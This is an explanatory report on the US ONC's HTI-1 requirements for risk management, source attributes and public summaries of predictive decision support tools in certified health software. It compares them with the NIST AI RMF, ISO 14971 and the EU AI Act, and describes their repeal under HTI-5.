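# Risk management and public summaries for predictive tools in US certified health software: the HTI-1 requirements and their repeal

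## Certified health software and the 2023 proposal on predictive tools

Developers of certified health software in the United States must analyse, mitigate and govern the risks of the predictive tools they supply with it, and publish a summary of how they do so. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification program, created these requirements in HTI-1, a rule it published on 9 January 2024. A later rule, HTI-5, ends them on 28 December 2026.

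A typical predictive tool is a score in a patient's electronic record that estimates the chance of sepsis or of readmission to hospital after discharge. The score comes from a model fitted to the records of earlier patients. The model's developer may be the company that sells the record software, another firm or the hospital itself, which makes it hard to settle who should be responsible for the risks.

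### The certification program

The HITECH Act of 2009 requires the National Coordinator to keep or recognise a voluntary certification program for health software, according to HTI-1, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024). Most large record vendors certify their products because hospitals in the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program and clinicians in Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System need certified software to meet the terms of those programs. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

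ONC writes the certification criteria, but private bodies it authorises, called ONC-ACBs, do most of the checking. They certify software and check that it stays compliant. Each certified unit is called a Health IT Module and may be a whole electronic record system or one part of it. Certified products appear in the Certified Health IT Product List (CHPL), a public database that also links to documents developers must disclose. ONC can conduct a "Direct Review" itself when it knows or reasonably believes that a breach exists.

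Congress defined a qualified electronic health record partly by its capacity to provide clinical decision support, and ONC includes a decision support criterion in its "Base EHR" definition, the core set of functions for a certified record system. Vendors can skip many of the other criteria, but a product must meet this one to satisfy the Base EHR definition, so a change to it affects nearly every seller of full record systems.

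### From written rules to learned models

ONC has had a decision support criterion since 2010. At first the software had to apply clinical rules, raise alerts in real time and report how many alerts users responded to. In 2012 ONC also required the software to show the source of its advice and present that advice at a relevant point in the clinician's work. The 2015 version, "clinical decision support" at § 170.315(a)(9) of the regulations, required four "source attributes" for each piece of advice, which were facts about its origin such as authorship, bibliography and funding.

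Facts of that kind suit rules written by experts. A doctor who doubts an alert about two interacting drugs can look up the guideline behind it. A citation is much less useful when the advice comes from a model that learned relationships from data, because the doctor needs to know which patients were in the data, what the model predicts and how it performed in other settings. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023), ONC proposed to replace the old criterion and argued that the spread of machine learning in decision support called for new kinds of information.

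ONC had evidence that widely used models can be biased or inaccurate. In *Science* in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a common algorithm for finding patients with high health needs gave Black patients lower scores than White patients with similar numbers of chronic conditions. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and Black patients' lower costs reflected structural bias and poorer access rather than better health. ONC thought that health systems using the scores to enrol people in preventive services may have selected far more White patients than equally ill Black patients. It also cited a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Andrew Wong and colleagues, who tested a proprietary sepsis model that many hospitals had adopted. The model performed relatively poorly on data from a health system other than the one that supplied its training data.

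Both studies show that a widely used tool can be wrong in ways its users do not notice. They are weaker evidence for any particular remedy. The cost model's flaw was the choice of what to predict, and a plain statement of the model's output might have exposed it. The sepsis result could not have appeared on a label until someone ran the test.

ONC's second argument was that the market for predictive models suffered from what economists call adverse selection. Developers know far more about the quality of their models than buyers do. Buyers who cannot tell a good model from a bad one will not pay extra for the good one, so developers of better, costlier models earn too little and leave the market. ONC thought voluntary disclosure had not solved this problem, and cited Lu and colleagues, who had compared commonly used clinical models against fifteen reporting guidelines and found low adherence.

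These arguments mostly support disclosure about individual models. ONC had less evidence from health care for also asking about the developer's organisation, and it borrowed from banking. It drew on US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on "model risk management" for the two ways a model can do harm: it may contain errors, or people may use a sound model in a setting it does not fit. ONC observed that health care, unlike finance, had no consistently applied framework for managing such risks. The analogy was reasonable, but ONC cited no trial or before-and-after study showing that published accounts of risk management make clinical models safer.

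### What counts as a predictive tool

ONC called the new category "predictive decision support intervention", or Predictive DSI. In 2023 it proposed to define this as technology intended to support decisions, using algorithms or models that derive relationships from training or example data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. "Intervention" here means something that happens in the user's workflow, such as an alert, a dashboard or a set of suggested orders, not a medical treatment.

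ONC gave examples of tools that were and were not covered. One covered tool was APACHE IV, which predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Its developers trained and validated it in 2006 on data from more than 100,000 people at 45 hospitals. Tools built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were also covered. A computer-readable clinical guideline was not covered, because experts had set its rules in advance. Nor was a simulation of operating-room use that ran on figures its developer had entered and had no training data.

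The proposal covered predictive tools that learned from data, whatever their complexity, so both a one-line regression equation and a neural network counted. A coded guideline also counted if it relied on a predicted value, such as a patient's estimated risk of heart disease. The proposal excluded models that look for patterns without predicting an unknown value, but ONC asked whether to include them.

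The definition also did not depend on how much harm a tool could do. ONC included tools for billing and scheduling as well as diagnosis, and it did not distinguish a score that a doctor considers from a system that starts an action the doctor must then contest. This made the definition fairly easy to apply, though it also meant that the proposal covered a low-stakes scheduling model but not a hand-written dosing rule, however dangerous an error in it might be.

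### What ONC proposed in April 2023

ONC published the proposal on 18 April 2023. A new criterion, "decision support interventions" at § 170.315(b)(11), would replace the old one, which would expire on 1 January 2025. Developers would have until 31 December 2024 to comply.

Each developer certifying to the new criterion would attest "yes" or "no" to whether its software "enables or interfaces with" Predictive DSIs that use any data from ONC's standard set of patient data. ONC defined both verbs broadly. Software "enables" a tool if it is technically capable of supporting the tool within itself, regardless of who built the tool or whether a user has switched it on. It "interfaces with" a tool that runs elsewhere if it launches the tool or delivers the output to users. Even a single sign-on link from the record to an outside application would qualify. A vendor could therefore have obligations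 for a model that a hospital had built for its own use.

Developers that attested "yes" would have to carry out three intervention risk management practices (IRM practices) for every such tool:

- **Risk analysis.** The developer would examine what could go wrong with the tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. ONC adapted this list from the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
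- **Risk mitigation.** The developer would act on the risks it had found. ONC wrote that this should cover ranking risks by likelihood and impact, planning for updates, and having a way to switch off a tool that performs out of line with its intended use. One of its suggestions was to pick a different quantity to predict, which is the repair the cost model needed.
- **Governance.** The developer would set policies and controls for its tools, including how it acquires, manages and uses data.

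ONC prescribed no method for any of this. It defined risk as a function of a harm's size and likelihood, and left those who design, deploy and use the technology to decide how much risk was tolerable. It took the same approach to quality in general. The proposal set a loose standard that tools be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe (FAVES), but ONC thought it premature to fix measures or thresholds and wanted users to judge for themselves.

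Developers would produce two sets of documents about their risk management practices. The first would cover each tool in detail, and developers would have to give it to ONC on request. ONC could then examine a developer's practices without opening a Direct Review, and it also expected to learn things useful for later policy. The second, called "summary information", would be public and would describe in general terms and plain language how the developer managed risk across all its tools. Anyone should be able to open it through a hyperlink without registering, accepting a click-through agreement or being asked for contact details.

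The developer's ONC-ACB would review the summary before certification and then post the link on the CHPL. Developers would then review both sets of documents every year and update them as needed. ONC said little about what an ONC-ACB should look for. The summary had to be detailed enough for a potential customer to understand the goals of the developer's practices, so a developer could pass the review with a clear account of its intentions and few results.

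ONC proposed a longer list of source attributes for Predictive DSIs, covering matters such as training data, external validation and fairness. Hospitals and other users could read these details for each tool inside the software, including how it had performed, while the public would see the general summary.

### Where the proposal was open to objection

ONC's task force on the proposed rule discussed the decision support proposals on 25 April 2023, a week after the rule was published. The agenda in ONC's *HTI-1 Proposed Rule Task Force 2023 Virtual Meeting* (2023) set aside 50 minutes of the 90-minute meeting for them. Public comments were due by 20 June. In its questions to commenters, ONC had already identified many of the proposals' weak points.

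The obvious difficulty for vendors was models built by others. A health record vendor cannot analyse the training data of a tool it did not build, and ONC accepted that the original builder would probably have to do that work. The vendor would then review whatever the builder supplied to find out whether the builder had managed the risks. ONC expected builders to provide the information, even those with no contract with the vendor, but it proposed no means of making them do so. For source attributes, ONC would let the software simply tell users that a fact about an outside party's tool was not available. It offered no equally clear alternative for the risk management practices, and asked commenters how vendors could best check that the work had been done.

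ONC also expected developers to worry about trade secrets. It promised to protect confidential material as far as federal law allowed and advised developers to mark it, but said they could not withhold detailed documentation to protect trade secrets.

ONC expected the burden to be low because it believed that many developers already managed these risks and that the documents would be a by-product. But if developers were already doing the work, the benefits would also be smaller, since most of the gain would have to come from publishing a general account of it.

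ONC thought hospitals were best placed to see how a tool performs on their own patients, and it wanted them to share responsibility for safety with developers. But its proposed duties applied to developers. A small hospital with no data scientists gains little from a validation statistic, and ONC asked what help hospitals and clinicians would need to judge a model once they had the information.

Under the proposal, patients and researchers would have received the least detail. ONC asked whether to make the source attributes public, reasoning that buyers could then compare tools before signing a contract and researchers could study them. It also asked whether software should be able to notify patients when a predictive tool had been used in their care. In comments on a separate civil rights proposal, the attorneys general of California, New York, Massachusetts and nineteen other states had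 already recommended stricter oversight of discrimination by algorithms.

The widest of these disagreements was over the phrase "enable or interface with", because its scope determined how many tools a vendor would be responsible for. In the final rule, ONC limited the risk management duty to Predictive DSIs that the developer supplies as part of its Health IT Module.

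## What the 2024 final rule required developers to do and publish

A developer's duties under the final rule fall into three layers. The wider the audience, the less detail the developer has to give.

| Layer | What it covers | Who can see it | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal practices | Risk analysis, mitigation and governance for each tool | The developer | § 170.315(b)(11)(vi) |
| Source attributes | 31 facts about each tool | Users chosen by the hospital or practice | § 170.315(b)(11)(iv) and (v) |
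| Public summary | The developer's practices in general terms | Anyone | § 170.523(f)(1)(xxi) |

### Which tools count as "supplied by" the developer

ONC adopted the phrase "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module" after developers objected to "enables or interfaces with". Developers said they could not know which models their customers had connected to the software. A developer that had truthfully attested "no" might face new duties months later because a single hospital had connected an outside model, so many expected to attest "yes" as a precaution. ONC agreed, dropped the attestation, and made the duty depend on what the developer itself chose to supply.

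ONC considers a developer to supply a tool when the developer takes on "stewardship and accountability" for it and explicitly offers customers the technical means to use it, regardless of who built it. For example, a sepsis model is covered whether it was built by the developer or by its subsidiary.

The rule also covers a sepsis model from another company if the developer includes it in the product. ONC's examples were LACE+, a published formula for predicting early death or readmission after discharge, and another firm's large language model. ONC reasoned that such a developer usually has a contract and close technical contact with the model's builder, and can get the information it needs.

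The rule does not cover a sepsis model that the hospital built, even if the model runs on data from the developer's record system and shows its score there. It also does not cover a model that the hospital buys elsewhere and connects itself. The same commercial model can therefore be covered at one hospital and not at another, depending on whether the developer or the hospital added it to the record system.

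Some commenters supported this exemption, saying that hospitals understand their own tools. ONC was less sure, noting that a clinician may use a hospital's model without knowing how colleagues developed or tested it. But ONC placed no duty on the hospital, and only required certified software to have fields where the hospital could record this information.

The developer also decides whether a technology is a Predictive DSI. ONC offers examples but does not assess particular algorithms. A language model that drafts clinical notes probably counts, while a body mass index calculator probably does not, because its formula was not learned from data. A developer that supplies no Predictive DSIs can still certify its software and has no risk management duty until it supplies one.

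### Risk analysis, mitigation and governance

The regulation is brief on what developers must do internally. Its text, which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reprints, requires an analysis of "potential risks and adverse impacts" for each tool in connection with eight characteristics. The paragraph does not define them, but in ordinary use they mean roughly this:

- Validity: the tool measures or predicts what it is supposed to, with useful accuracy.
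- Reliability: it performs consistently over time under the same conditions.
- Robustness: it keeps working when conditions change, for example when data are missing or the patients are different.
- Fairness: it does not serve some groups of patients worse than others without good reason.
- Intelligibility: users can understand the output well enough to act on it sensibly.
- Safety: using it does not put patients at undue risk of harm.
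- Security: outsiders cannot tamper with the tool or get at its data.
- Privacy: its training and use respect the limits on personal health information.

In a May 2024 guide for developers, ONC (2024) suggested identifying who would suffer each harm, where the risk comes from, and how large and likely it is. As in the proposal, the developer may use any method.

The developer must then apply practices to mitigate, though not necessarily eliminate, the risks that its analysis identified. ONC's suggestions include controlling changes to the model, continuing to validate it, and having subject matter experts help measure its performance. The duty covers only risks the developer has found, so a shallow analysis leads to little mitigation.

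Governance means "policies and implemented controls", including for data. The word "implemented" suggests that a written policy nobody follows is not enough. ONC encouraged developers to assign responsibilities and reporting lines, check that staff carry out the risk work as planned, and set up a way to escalate serious problems to senior managers.

Governance is harder when the developer supplies another company's model. ONC pointed to a US bank regulator's questionnaire, which covers whether management obtains ongoing performance results for models from outside firms. The May 2024 guide is misleading here because ONC wrote that developers need not review other parties' risk management information, but left out the final rule's exception for models that the developer supplies.

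Many commenters wanted ONC to be more specific, and several asked for strict duties on high-risk tools and lighter duties on other tools. ONC replied that the certification program is not based on levels of risk, though developers could apply more rigour to some tools than to others. Other commenters warned that clinicians have no training in judging whether a model is fair or valid and no accepted standard to judge it by. ONC declined to set measures or thresholds because the right ones would vary with the technology and its use. It also refused to list harms that would disqualify a developer, to require liability insurance, or to make developers test each model in real settings.

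This flexibility lets one short paragraph cover both a scheduling model and a sepsis alert, but it also makes it hard to show that a developer has done too little.

### What users of the software can see

ONC counts 31 source attributes for each Predictive DSI, compared with 13 for conventional decision support, which it calls "evidence-based". The 31 cover the tool's developer and funding, intended use, known risks, training data, work on fairness, outside validation, measured performance, monitoring and updates.

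Certified software must have fields for all of these, whoever built the tool, but the software's developer must fill them in only for tools it supplies. Selected users at the hospital can add or change entries, for instance after testing a model on their own patients. The developer is not responsible for what they write.

For the tools it supplies, the developer may mark 11 of the 31 entries as unavailable. Those 11 cover external validation, performance on outside or local data, evidence about patient outcomes, and the schedule for updates and corrections. The other 20 must be complete and up to date, although ONC makes some allowance for published formulas whose original training data the developer cannot obtain.

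Some of the most useful entries are optional. The rule does not require developers to run outside tests like the one Wong and colleagues ran on the sepsis model, but a developer that learns of a result must add it. ONC gave the example of a fairness test done at a customer's site after the tool is in use.

ONC did not require outside companies to supply these facts for tools that a hospital buys separately. It expected market pressure to lead them to do so, and compared hospitals to car buyers, who have reason to prefer a vehicle with a complete history report. One commenter wanted a plain fact sheet on training data, bias and performance. ONC answered that the source attributes included much of this information, but declined "at this time" to require developers to publish them.

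### The public summary

The summary requirement appears among the duties of the ONC-ACBs. The developer submits the summary through a public hyperlink, under *Principles of proper conduct for ONC-ACBs* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. According to ONC's guide, the ONC-ACB reviews the summary before certification and posts it on the CHPL, as in the proposal.

Anyone must be able to open the summary directly, "without any preconditions or additional steps". This rules out the barriers ONC named in its proposal, such as registration forms, and on a plain reading it also rules out passwords and fees.

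Developers show that they meet the decision support criterion by attesting to it, and in May 2024 ONC had no test tool or test procedure for it. An ONC-ACB may ask for further documents. It can readily check that the link works and that the summary covers analysis, mitigation and governance, but the regulation gives it no standard for judging the quality of the practices.

Developers had objected that a public summary would expose trade secrets and give the public little of value. ONC disagreed on both points. It said a summary could omit code, model tuning, parameter choices and how the developer selected individual variables. It also wanted patients, researchers and policymakers to have the information, as a way to build trust.

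ONC was less clear about how much a summary must contain. It wrote that it trusted developers to choose the level of detail "according to their own judgments", but in the same answer it said they must describe the risks most users encounter in enough detail for customers, patients or researchers to make informed decisions. The regulation itself does not include that requirement, so a developer that wrote very little would have a good defence.

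ONC also dropped its proposal that developers give it detailed records on request, so the summary is the only account of a developer's risk management that outsiders routinely receive. This made the summary more important than ONC had planned. Commenters had said they could not obtain such records from other companies, and worried about proprietary information. ONC could have met much of the objection by limiting the requirement to tools that developers supplied themselves. Elsewhere in the final rule, ONC still wrote that developers must "engage in and document" their practices, but the regulation prescribes no internal record.

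### Start dates and upkeep

Developers had until 31 December 2024 to apply the practices and submit their summaries. Some commenters had asked for 24 to 36 months to build, test and install the new functions. ONC kept the date because it thought the work on predictive tools was urgent. To reduce the burden on developers, it gave them more time to meet other new criteria, in some cases until January 2026.

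From 1 January 2025, § 170.402(b)(4) required developers to review all three layers on an ongoing basis and update them "as necessary". ONC wanted an explicit duty because models and the data behind them change, and an outdated description could lead a hospital to use a tool on the wrong patients.

ONC received no substantive comments on the proposed annual review and gave no clear reason for dropping the annual interval. It described the final requirement as "substantially similar" and in one place still called it an "annual review process", but the regulation has no annual deadline.

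Some early descriptions of the final rule include requirements that were only in the proposal. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Analysis* (2023), a fact sheet from a health technology association, lists three of these: annual review, detailed documents for ONC on request, and coverage of every tool that the software "enables or interfaces with". It also limits the source attribute duty to tools that the developer created, but the duty also covers other companies' tools that the developer supplies.

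### An invented example: a sepsis alert

Suppose a developer supplies a sepsis alert with its record system and tests it on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The alert flags 100 patients, including 30 of the 50 with sepsis. It flags 21 of the 30 sepsis patients in group A (70%) and 9 of the 20 in group B (45%). These figures are made up.

In its risk analysis, the developer would note under validity that the alert finds 60% of cases and that 30% of its alerts are correct. Under safety, it would record that 20 patients with sepsis get no alert and that 70 other patients get false alarms, which take up staff time and may lead staff to ignore the alert.

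The difference between the groups is a fairness risk. If the alert worked as well in group B as in group A, it would catch 14 of the 20 cases there instead of 9. But the samples are small, and chance could explain the gap. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of cases caught run from about 52% to 83% for group A and from 26% to 66% for group B. A careful developer would still treat the gap as a risk and test more patients. It would also need other evidence for characteristics such as robustness and security, which these figures don't measure.

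To mitigate the risk, the developer would look for the cause of the gap. Perhaps doctors order the relevant blood tests later for patients in group B, so the model has less data on them. The developer could retrain the model to depend less on those tests. It could also lower the score that triggers an alert, which would probably catch more cases in both groups but add to the 70 false alarms. In the meantime, it could warn hospitals that the alert missed more than half of the cases in group B. Any of these steps would count as mitigation under the rule, which does not require the developer to close the gap.

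The developer's governance policy would set out who makes these decisions. It might name the person who can withdraw the alert, and require a new test by group every three months and any gap above ten percentage points to be reported to senior management. It would also cover where the patient data came from, who may use them and how accurately hospitals record which group a patient belongs to. The developer itself would choose the three-month interval and the ten-point threshold.

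Hospital users should see some of the results in the source attributes. If the 1,000 patients came from the same source as the training data, the developer must report on validity and fairness in that test, but it can choose the measures. Instead of the 70% and 45% figures, it could report how often alerts are correct in each group, which might look better. If the patients came from another health system, the developer would report the results in the fields for external data, and it could not mark those fields as unavailable once it had them.

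The public summary would not have to contain any of these figures, so a patient or researcher who read it might not learn that the alert had missed 11 of 20 cases in group B. The developer could write only that it tests its tools for differences between patient groups, that a committee reviews the results, and that it retrains or adjusts models when it finds a problem.

The rule also does not set a threshold for acceptable risk. It has no minimum share of cases that a sepsis alert must catch and no maximum gap between groups, so the developer could keep supplying this alert without its performance putting them in breach of the rule. Other laws, including those against discrimination in health care, might still prevent this, and ONC stressed that the rule does not change developers' and hospitals' duties under them.

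## How the requirements compare with the NIST framework and other standards

ONC took its list of characteristics from the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which also leaves users to decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST, a US agency that develops technical standards, released the framework on 26 January 2023. Congress had directed the work in a 2020 law on artificial intelligence. The framework is voluntary and covers every sector.

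### The four functions and seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) groups the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, assign responsibility, train staff and plan for failures in other companies' models. This function runs through the other three.
- Map: work out what the system is for, where people will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. The organisation should then know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead.
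- Measure: test the system before and during use, and record which risks the tests cannot capture.
- Manage: rank the risks, act on the most serious ones and keep watching the system in use.

The functions break down into 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long. One is that the organisation has assigned responsibility for switching off a system that departs from its intended use. NIST warns that the list is not a checklist and lets users pick the parts that suit their resources, so two companies can both follow the framework and do very different amounts of work.

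NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be safe, privacy-enhanced, valid and reliable, and fair, which includes managing harmful bias. It should also be explainable and interpretable, secure and resilient, and accountable and transparent. NIST expects these characteristics to conflict at times. For instance, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which may matter most for small groups of patients. HTI-1 lists its own characteristics but doesn't mention such trade-offs.

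Version 1.0 of the NIST framework still appears to be current in early December 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). In August 2026 NIST was still describing the revision on that site as in progress. Since releasing version 1.0, NIST has published related documents, including a July 2024 profile on generative AI, described in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, and an August 2026 draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

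The revision will most obviously affect the part of the govern function that covers workforce diversity. It is less clear whether the fairness characteristic will change. The duty in HTI-1 would stay the same either way, because ONC wrote its eight characteristics into the regulation.

### Whether following NIST was enough

In its May 2024 guide, ONC described the eight characteristics as topics "identified in" the NIST framework. But the regulation's text on risk management does not name the framework, and ONC told developers that it did not prescribe any particular framework or standard. It encouraged them to look at NIST's work and at an international standard on AI risk management. For models from other companies, it pointed them to the part of the NIST framework's govern function that deals with outside software.

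Neither the regulation nor the guide treats use of the NIST framework as proof of compliance. ONC wrote only that such resources could help developers structure their practices "while addressing several of the identified risks", not all eight. A developer that applied the whole framework to every tool would almost certainly have met the duty to manage risk, but would still have had to publish a summary. If it had applied only a few subcategories to the company as a whole, it might not have done the required analysis of each tool.

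### Matching the terms

| HTI-1 term | Nearest NIST term | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Valid and reliable | Close |
| Reliability | Valid and reliable | Close |
| Robustness | Part of "valid and reliable" | Partial: NIST gives it no heading of its own |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Close, though NIST describes several kinds of bias |
| Intelligibility | Explainable and interpretable | Partial: nearer to "interpretable" |
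| Safety | Safe | Close |
| Security | Secure and resilient | Close on security; HTI-1 does not list resilience |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Close |
| Risk analysis | Measure, and parts of map | Partial: HTI-1 requires no testing |
| Risk mitigation | Manage | Partial: HTI-1 requires no decision on whether to proceed |
| Governance | Govern | Same subject, far less detail in HTI-1 |

HTI-1 gives robustness its own heading, while NIST treats it as contributing to validity. NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances. The separate heading is useful because a sepsis alert with good average accuracy may still work poorly at a hospital with different patients. But HTI-1 requires only an analysis of robustness, not a test, and a developer with no outside data can mark those source attributes as unavailable. NIST, by contrast, wants accuracy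 measures to show that results hold beyond the training conditions.

Intelligibility matches the NIST framework less closely. NIST separates explainability (how a system works) from interpretability (what its output means for the user's purpose). If intelligibility means that a clinician can act sensibly on a score, a developer could satisfy it without explaining how the model works.

None of HTI-1's eight characteristics corresponds to NIST's "accountable and transparent". HTI-1 covers much of the transparency through the source attributes and the public summary, and some of the accountability through governance. NIST also links transparency to redress for people harmed by a wrong output, and calls for a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against results. HTI-1's risk management duty gives patients no such route. Certified software must let clinicians send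 feedback on conventional, evidence-based decision support, but this requirement does not extend to Predictive DSIs.

The map function corresponds mainly to the source attributes. These include the tool's intended use, target patients, end users and known risks (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking*, 2026). But a developer can fill in those fields after finishing the model, whereas NIST wants the answers to shape the decision whether to build it.

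Outside the source attributes, the regulation requires only an analysis of "potential risks and adverse impacts". ONC's guidance suggested, but did not require, that developers consider whom each risk affects, including groups and society at large, which comes close to one of NIST's subcategories. HTI-1 doesn't require developers to consult affected people or to compare the tool with an alternative that uses no AI. The developer of the hypothetical sepsis alert could consider all eight characteristics without asking whether a night shift has enough nurses to respond.

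### Legal force, scope and checking

HTI-1 has legal force that the NIST framework lacks, because a vendor that ignores the duty puts its certification at risk.

The NIST framework applies to more parties than HTI-1 because it addresses everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses an AI system. A hospital that built its own sepsis model would fall under the framework but have no obligations under HTI-1. NIST reasons that developers often don't know how customers will use a system, and that customers may not notice when their own use creates new risks.

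NIST's framework also covers more of a tool's life, from the first plans to its withdrawal. Under HTI-1, the developer's duty starts when it supplies the tool. The governance requirement covers how the developer acquired its data, but an analysis written after the model was finished would probably comply. Once hospitals are using the tool, the developer must review its practices and update them "as necessary", but ONC only suggests continued validation. NIST wants organisations to monitor systems in use, plan for incidents, let people override the system, and tell affected communities about errors.

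HTI-1 is stricter than the NIST framework about publication because it requires a public summary. NIST asks for extensive documentation but doesn't require any of it to be public, and it accepts that companies need to protect proprietary information.

Outside checking is weak in both the NIST framework and HTI-1. The NIST framework calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system, so the reviewer may be a colleague of the developers. Under HTI-1, an ONC-Authorized Certification Body (ONC-ACB) that is independent of the developer reviews the public summary but does not test the tool.

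Neither HTI-1 nor the NIST framework sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. NIST expects each organisation to set and document its own risk tolerance, to show that the remaining risk stays within it, and to stop development or use when the risk is unacceptable. HTI-1 does not require developers to set any limit, even one they choose themselves. This is probably its most serious gap, because without a stated limit it is hard for anyone, including the developer's own managers, to say that the mitigation fell short.

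### Two stricter schemes

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to start with a plan that sets criteria for acceptable risk, including criteria for harms whose probability it cannot estimate. The manufacturer then identifies hazards from intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must reduce it through safer design where possible, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. It may accept a risk that is still too high only if reducing it further is impracticable and the medical benefits outweigh the risk. It must also judge the remaining risks as a whole, keep a file that traces each hazard through these steps, and collect information after the device is sold. The standard is voluntary, though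 the US Food and Drug Administration recognises it, and it lets the manufacturer decide how much risk is acceptable. ONC listed a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning among its optional resources. Under HTI-1, warning hospitals that the invented sepsis alert misses many cases in group B would count as mitigation by itself, but ISO 14971 would require the manufacturer to try safer design and protective measures first.

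Article 9 of the EU's AI Act legally requires a similar process for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider must run a documented risk management system throughout the AI system's life, covering foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must reduce the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, to a level it judges acceptable. It must also test the AI system before sale against measures and thresholds it defined in advance, and later take account of monitoring results. The Act sets no numerical limit either. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as the triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI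 in products under other EU safety laws, a group that included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

### The argument over flexible duties

ONC had good reasons to avoid detailed rules. Predictive DSIs range from a published readmission formula to a large language model, and no single set of tests suits them all. NIST likewise leaves thresholds to human judgement, and it warns that people can game or oversimplify measures. If ONC had required alerts to catch a minimum share of sepsis cases, a developer could have met the requirement by lowering the score that triggers the alert, which would also have caused more false alarms.

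A device-style risk file would also be out of proportion for a small vendor whose only Predictive DSI is a scheduling model. NIST acknowledges that smaller organisations may face different challenges from large ones.

ONC allowed rigour to vary but did not tie it to the harm a tool could do, so a developer may examine its sepsis alert no more closely than its scheduling model. Even for a dangerous model, the developer can write a paragraph on each characteristic, adopt a governance policy, attest that it complies and publish a general summary. NIST, by contrast, says that the highest risks call for the most thorough process.

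ONC could not answer this objection with evidence that the framework works, because in 2023 NIST listed studies of the framework's effectiveness as future work. NIST also conceded that using the framework would not by itself give organisations the right incentives.

ISO 14971 suggests that ONC could have set substantive requirements and still left developers flexibility. ONC could have let developers choose their own measures and limits but required them to write these down before testing, record the results, and justify supplying any tool that missed the limits. Under the invented developer's policy, any gap between groups of more than ten percentage points goes to senior managers, who may then do nothing. If ONC had required a justification, they would have had to fix the alert's 25-point gap or explain in writing why the alert was worth supplying anyway. A scheduling model might need only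 a page of documentation. The extra cost would have been modest if, as ONC believed, many developers were already managing these risks, but someone outside the company would still have had to read the records.

The loose wording also made the duty harder to defend. Developers could choose different measures and did not have to publish results, so neither supporters nor critics could easily show whether the duty had made any tool safer. When ONC proposed removing it, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

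## The published summaries and the repeal, 2025–2026

HTI-1's risk management requirements took full effect at the start of 2025, so they will have lasted just under two years when HTI-5 removes them. There is little public evidence of what they achieved. Anyone can open the developers' summaries through the CHPL, but researchers have published little or nothing about their quality. There is also no widely reported case of ONC or an ONC-ACB acting against a developer over a poor summary.

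That silence is hard to interpret. Developers may have complied, or HTI-1's wording may have been so loose that little clearly breached it. ONC was also loosening other parts of the certification program. When it proposed HTI-5, it cited two 2025 notices that eased developers' duties to report usage measures and to test their software in real settings.

There is slightly more evidence about the source attributes. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on AI governance for academic medical centres, makes them a required item on the checklist for any clinical AI tool a centre is considering. It adds that the requirement led several major centres to adopt the model card format. This shows that some review teams wanted the information, but not how many hospitals used it or whether any rejected a tool because of it.

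The handbook also overstates the law. It treats any vendor that cannot supply the documentation as out of compliance, although HTI-1 applied only to developers of certified software and let them mark 11 of the 31 entries as unavailable. It also says hospitals must be able to produce all 31 entries for models they build themselves, which ONC never required. In this case, HTI-1 seems to have influenced what a hospital asked of itself and its suppliers well beyond what the rule required.

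### From proposal to final rule

On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which made it federal policy to reduce what private parties spend on complying with regulations. ONC published the HTI-5 proposal on 29 December 2025. It would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, revised seven and left 19 unchanged. One revision would "fully remove" what ONC now called the AI model card requirements.

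ONC's general argument for the repeal, Healthcare Dive reported, was that the market had already adopted many of the requirements, other regulations duplicated some of them, and others were too costly for software companies. ONC also wanted to rebuild the program around FHIR, a standard that lets different health software exchange data. In a separate notice, it withdrew the unfinished parts of an earlier proposal, HTI-2, citing emerging AI technologies as one reason, according to Covington.

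ONC argued that certification was probably no longer the main reason for improvement in some areas, because developers had shown for years that their products could meet the criteria. It did not expect them to change their products once the criteria were removed. This argument is reasonable for a function such as recording a patient's family history, which had been in the program for more than 12 years, but it applies poorly to the predictive tool requirements, which developers had been subject to for less than a year.

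Comments were due by 27 February 2026. In a letter sent to ONC that day about the model cards, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) described HTI-1's requirements as a response to the spread of automated decision tools trained on patient records. A large majority of the comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule. That majority does not settle who was right, because people who object to a change are more likely to write in, and many software companies can comment through one trade association.

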